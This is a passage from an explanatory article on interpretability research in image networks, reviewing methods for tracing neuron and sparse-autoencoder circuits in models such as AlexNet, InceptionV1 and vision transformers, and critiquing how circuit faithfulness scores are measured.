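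Some neurons kept their pattern of activations with 0.1 per cent of their kernels, while others lost it quickly as kernels were removed. Across the networks tested, including an Inception model, keeping the kernels with the largest estimated effects worked better than keeping those with the largest weights.

The test is fairly lenient, because correlation ignores scale. If the pruned neuron's activations were half as large on every picture, the correlation would still be 1, but the next layer would receive a much weaker signal.

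### Two circuits for one neuron

The same method can test whether a mixed neuron really is mixed. Olah and colleagues found nothing in common between the cats and cars that activate neuron 4e:55, but they could share a feature that people fail to notice. If they do, the network would use the same connections to respond to both, whereas two separate features should each have their own connections.

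Hamblin and colleagues studied a neuron in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer that responds to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. They pruned the network twice, once to preserve the response to terriers and once to preserve the response to cylinders. As they removed more kernels, each circuit kept the response it was pruned to preserve long after it had lost the other. The two circuits used mostly the same kernels in the first layer and diverged in later layers.

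As a control, the team mixed the terriers and cylinders, split them into two random halves, and pruned a circuit for each half. The two circuits overlapped heavily and worked equally well on both halves. So the separation comes from the difference between terriers and cylinders, not from pruning with different pictures.

This is good evidence that the neuron combines two features, but the case was favourable. The team had trained this version of AlexNet with a penalty that pushes whole kernels towards zero, and had searched for neurons whose top pictures fell into clear groups. Mixed neurons in an ordinary network may have connections that are harder to separate.

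*PURE* (2024), by Maximilian Dreyer and colleagues, turns the idea into a general way of splitting neurons. For each picture that strongly activates a neuron, the method scores how much each neuron in an earlier layer contributed, then groups the pictures with similar scores. If snout and fur detectors supply the activation on some pictures and wheel detectors supply it on others, the method splits the neuron into a dog part and a car part. In 2025, Robin Hesse and colleagues changed the network itself, replacing a mixed neuron with several neurons that each respond to one concept and dividing its incoming weights among them. This works when the concepts produce different patterns of activation in the previous layer.

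Splitting a neuron by its inputs makes the incoming weights easier to read, but it doesn't separate the neuron's effects on later neurons. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, snout + wheel) and has a weight of 2 to a later neuron. If neither input is ever negative, two new neurons, max(0, snout) and max(0, wheel), can replace it, but both need the outgoing weight of 2. The later neuron still receives the same signal from a dog as from a car, and the network still needs other neurons to distinguish them.

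### Circuits for pictures and labels

*Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that traces circuits from a few example pictures of a concept. It scores the links between neurons in different layers by multiplying activations by derivatives. In InceptionV1, Olah's group had already traced by hand a circuit that feeds the car detector in mixed4c. The program recovered all three mixed4b neurons in that circuit. It also found other car-detecting neurons in every layer it searched, so the hand-traced circuit was correct but probably incomplete.

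In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) traced concepts instead of neurons. They divided pictures with the same label into segments with similar activations, then grouped similar segments from different pictures into concepts. They extended the TCAV method to link concepts in two layers. A link's strength is the share of the later concept's examples that would move closer to that concept if their activations in the earlier layer shifted along the earlier concept's direction. Like TCAV, this measures how often the earlier concept helps, but not how much.

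For the jay label in InceptionV1, they found four concepts in the last module: blue jays, other jays and two kinds of background. The two background concepts depended only on background concepts in mixed4c, such as branches and green leaves, while the two jay concepts depended on both bird parts and backgrounds. Across 50 labels and several networks, about two concepts per label remained just before the output, typically the object and its surroundings. If dog breeds follow the same pattern, a circuit for a breed will include some background concepts, such as a lawn or sofa.

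Kwon, Lee and Choi (*Granular Concept Circuits*, 2025) work in the opposite direction. They start with neurons that respond unusually strongly to one picture, set each to zero, and see which neurons in the next layer lose activation. They keep a link only if the two neurons also share enough of the pictures that activate them most strongly. A single picture usually gives many small circuits. For a photograph of a scoreboard, they found 17.

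In ResNet-50, the average logit over 100 pictures was 17.17. Removing the neurons in a picture's circuits lowered it to 6.41. Removing the same number of neurons lowered it only to 15.66 when they were chosen at random, and to 16.12 when they were chosen from outside the circuits. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the circuits are faithful and complete, but the experiment never ran a circuit alone, so it does not measure faithfulness as the formula above defines it. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the method starts from neurons that are highly active on the picture, while many of the randomly chosen neurons may have been nearly inactive.

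One of their examples is a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, that ResNet-50 labelled "soccer ball". The team switched off or doubled each circuit in the last part of the network and measured the logit for "schipperke". Switching off a circuit related to soccer balls raised that logit strongly. Among the circuits they doubled, one related to schipperkes raised the logit most. So the network contained evidence for the right breed, but other evidence outweighed it.

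*EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) first reduces a picture to the few pixels that a network needs for its answer, then draws a circuit from the neurons that these pixels activate most. For a photograph of an Entlebucher, a Swiss breed, ResNet-18 needed only about 5 per cent of the pixels, and its confidence rose from 26 to 53 per cent when the rest were removed. For another dog, the remaining pixels included the leash. The method scores connections by the size of their weights and ignores the signs, so it does not distinguish connections that inhibit a neuron from those that excite it.

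### Reading a vision transformer through its latents

The most extensive test of automatic circuits in image networks is the residual replacement model of Jinyeong Kim and colleagues. A vision transformer passes its main activations, called the residual stream, from layer to layer, and each layer adds its own results to them. The team trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at each layer of CLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained with labels, then traced circuits through the autoencoders' latents instead of the neurons.

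To find out what the latents respond to, they examined 200 per layer in each network by hand, 6,600 in all. Early latents mostly respond to colours and lines within a single patch, and later ones to objects and their parts. One latent in layer 5 responds to the foreheads of various animals. The team defines its "object" category with examples that include "dog" and "dog's nose".

They also compared latents with neurons in a blind test. For each layer, raters judged whether each item in a random mixture of 640 latents and neurons was interpretable. "Yes" counted as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. Both the researchers and 16 students from outside the field rated the latents clearly higher in every layer. Scores were lowest in the middle layers, where some latents respond to things like vanishing points or the gap between two objects. The raters saw the patches and pictures that produced the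 strongest activations, so, as with single neurons, we can infer little about weaker responses from the ratings.

The table shows the average faithfulness of the circuits on 1,500 ImageNet pictures, in per cent.

| Circuit made of | Trained with labels | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 24.9 | 24.7 | 25.0 |
| Selected neurons | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Random latents | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
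| Selected latents | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |

Latents do much better than neurons in all three networks, but the scores also depend on the search method. Derivatives in vision transformers are noisy, so the team used a method that corrects them. Without the correction, the first network's score was 74.2 per cent for selected latents and only 26.3 per cent for selected neurons, barely better than random. Someone who saw only the uncorrected scores might have concluded that neurons form no useful circuits.

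Jinyeong Kim and colleagues also wrote their own version of Rajaram and colleagues' method, which had no public code, and applied it to the same latents. It reached a faithfulness of 56.3 per cent in the network trained with labels, but it did slightly better than Kim and colleagues' own method when they measured how much removing a circuit's latents weakens the later latents in the same circuit. Unlike their method, Rajaram and colleagues' method scores links between layers rather than effects on the final answer.

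### What the 94.1 per cent averages over

The score of 94.1 per cent combines results from circuits of different sizes. For each picture, the team measured faithfulness at 11 circuit sizes, counted any value above 1 as 1, and took the area under the resulting curve. The sizes were 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 per cent of the number of latents in the largest layer.

How much each circuit size counts toward the score depends on the scale used to draw the curve. On an ordinary scale, sizes from 50 to 100 per cent take up half the width. A method whose circuits explained nothing at any size up to 50 per cent, and everything at 100, would then score 25 per cent. Random neurons scored almost exactly that, so a score of 30.2 for random latents is probably less impressive than it sounds.

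The circuits people read are far smaller. The team's diagrams show the top three latents in each layer, which is about 0.1 per cent of the latents in layers that have more than 3,000. On an ordinary scale, all circuits of up to 1 per cent can together contribute at most one point to the total. A readable diagram could therefore explain much less of the answer than a score of 94.1 per cent suggests.

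The diagrams are still plausible. In the network trained with labels, the circuit for a photograph of a tabby cat starts with latents for fur texture and whiskers. Latents for whiskers and an eye then feed one for a cat's face, and latents for stripes and animal fur help form the final "tabby" latent. The team also found that lines combine into curves in these transformers, much as they do in InceptionV1. This further supports Olah and colleagues' claim that similar circuits form in different networks.

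But a diagram doesn't show where features are in the picture, because the team averaged each latent over all the patches to keep the calculation manageable. Such a circuit can show that a muzzle and an ear contribute to a label, but not whether it matters that they are in the right places, as it seems to in InceptionV1's dog-head circuit.

### From one picture to dogs in general

Each of these circuits explains the answer for one picture. A circuit for a beagle on a lawn might include features for grass that are missing from the circuit for a beagle on a sofa. Averaging many circuits for the same label does not solve this problem, because the network may reach that label by different pathways, as Jinyeong Kim and colleagues point out.

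Some parts of a circuit do generalise from one picture to another. In a comparison of circuits with 100 latents per layer, those for pictures with the same label shared more latents in later layers, while those for pictures with different labels still shared few. Circuits for different species can also have parts in common. In DINOv2, the circuits for a hare and a goose both contain latent 316 of layer 4 and latent 1225 of layer 5, which respond to animals' eyes. A dog's circuit may well contain these latents too, but they would not distinguish a dog from a goose.

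The strongest evidence that a single picture can reveal something general comes from an experiment on misleading clues. Freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti, and the circuit for one such picture contained a graffiti latent. The team found a similar latent for each of seven labels, removed these latents, and tested how well the network distinguished pictures of the real object from pictures with only the misleading clue. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while overall accuracy fell only from 84.9 to 84.8 per cent. A method that analyses all the training pictures for a label reached 0.917.

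To find a general dog circuit, researchers would need to target the dog score, which combines the logits of all the breeds. They would have to trace the circuit on many pictures of many breeds, then test it on breeds and backgrounds they had not used. The choice of pictures can matter a great deal. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Žukowska and colleagues, 2026) describes circuits made of neurons as brittle in this respect. It also describes a possible remedy from *Certified Circuits* (2026), which guarantees that the decision to include a neuron would stay the same after a limited number of changes to the set of examples.

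The replacement values would matter too. Žukowska and colleagues cut the object out of the picture, fill the hole with plausible background, and use the activations from this altered picture. For a dog on a lawn, the grass would remain in both versions, so the circuit would explain only what the dog adds. Jinyeong Kim and colleagues use typical activations instead, so the lawn could be part of the circuit. Both choices are valid, but their scores measure different things.

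Even with all these choices fixed, a high faithfulness score may not identify the best circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that a good average can hide failures on individual inputs, and that many published circuits fail strict tests of whether they are both sufficient and necessary. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size that the same program had found for the same task. The circuit with the higher faithfulness score sometimes performed worse on new inputs. Those tasks used text prompts, so it is unclear how often this happens with pictures.

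Finally, the latents do not capture everything in the residual stream. Jinyeong Kim and colleagues chose autoencoders that left less than 15 per cent of the variation unexplained, and they included this remainder in their circuits as an extra, unnamed part. In the circuit for a photograph of a green apple, the remainder seemed to contribute significantly to later latents between layers 0 and 1 and between layers 8 and 9. If a dog's circuit relied on the remainder in the same way, the diagram would show that it mattered but not what it represented.
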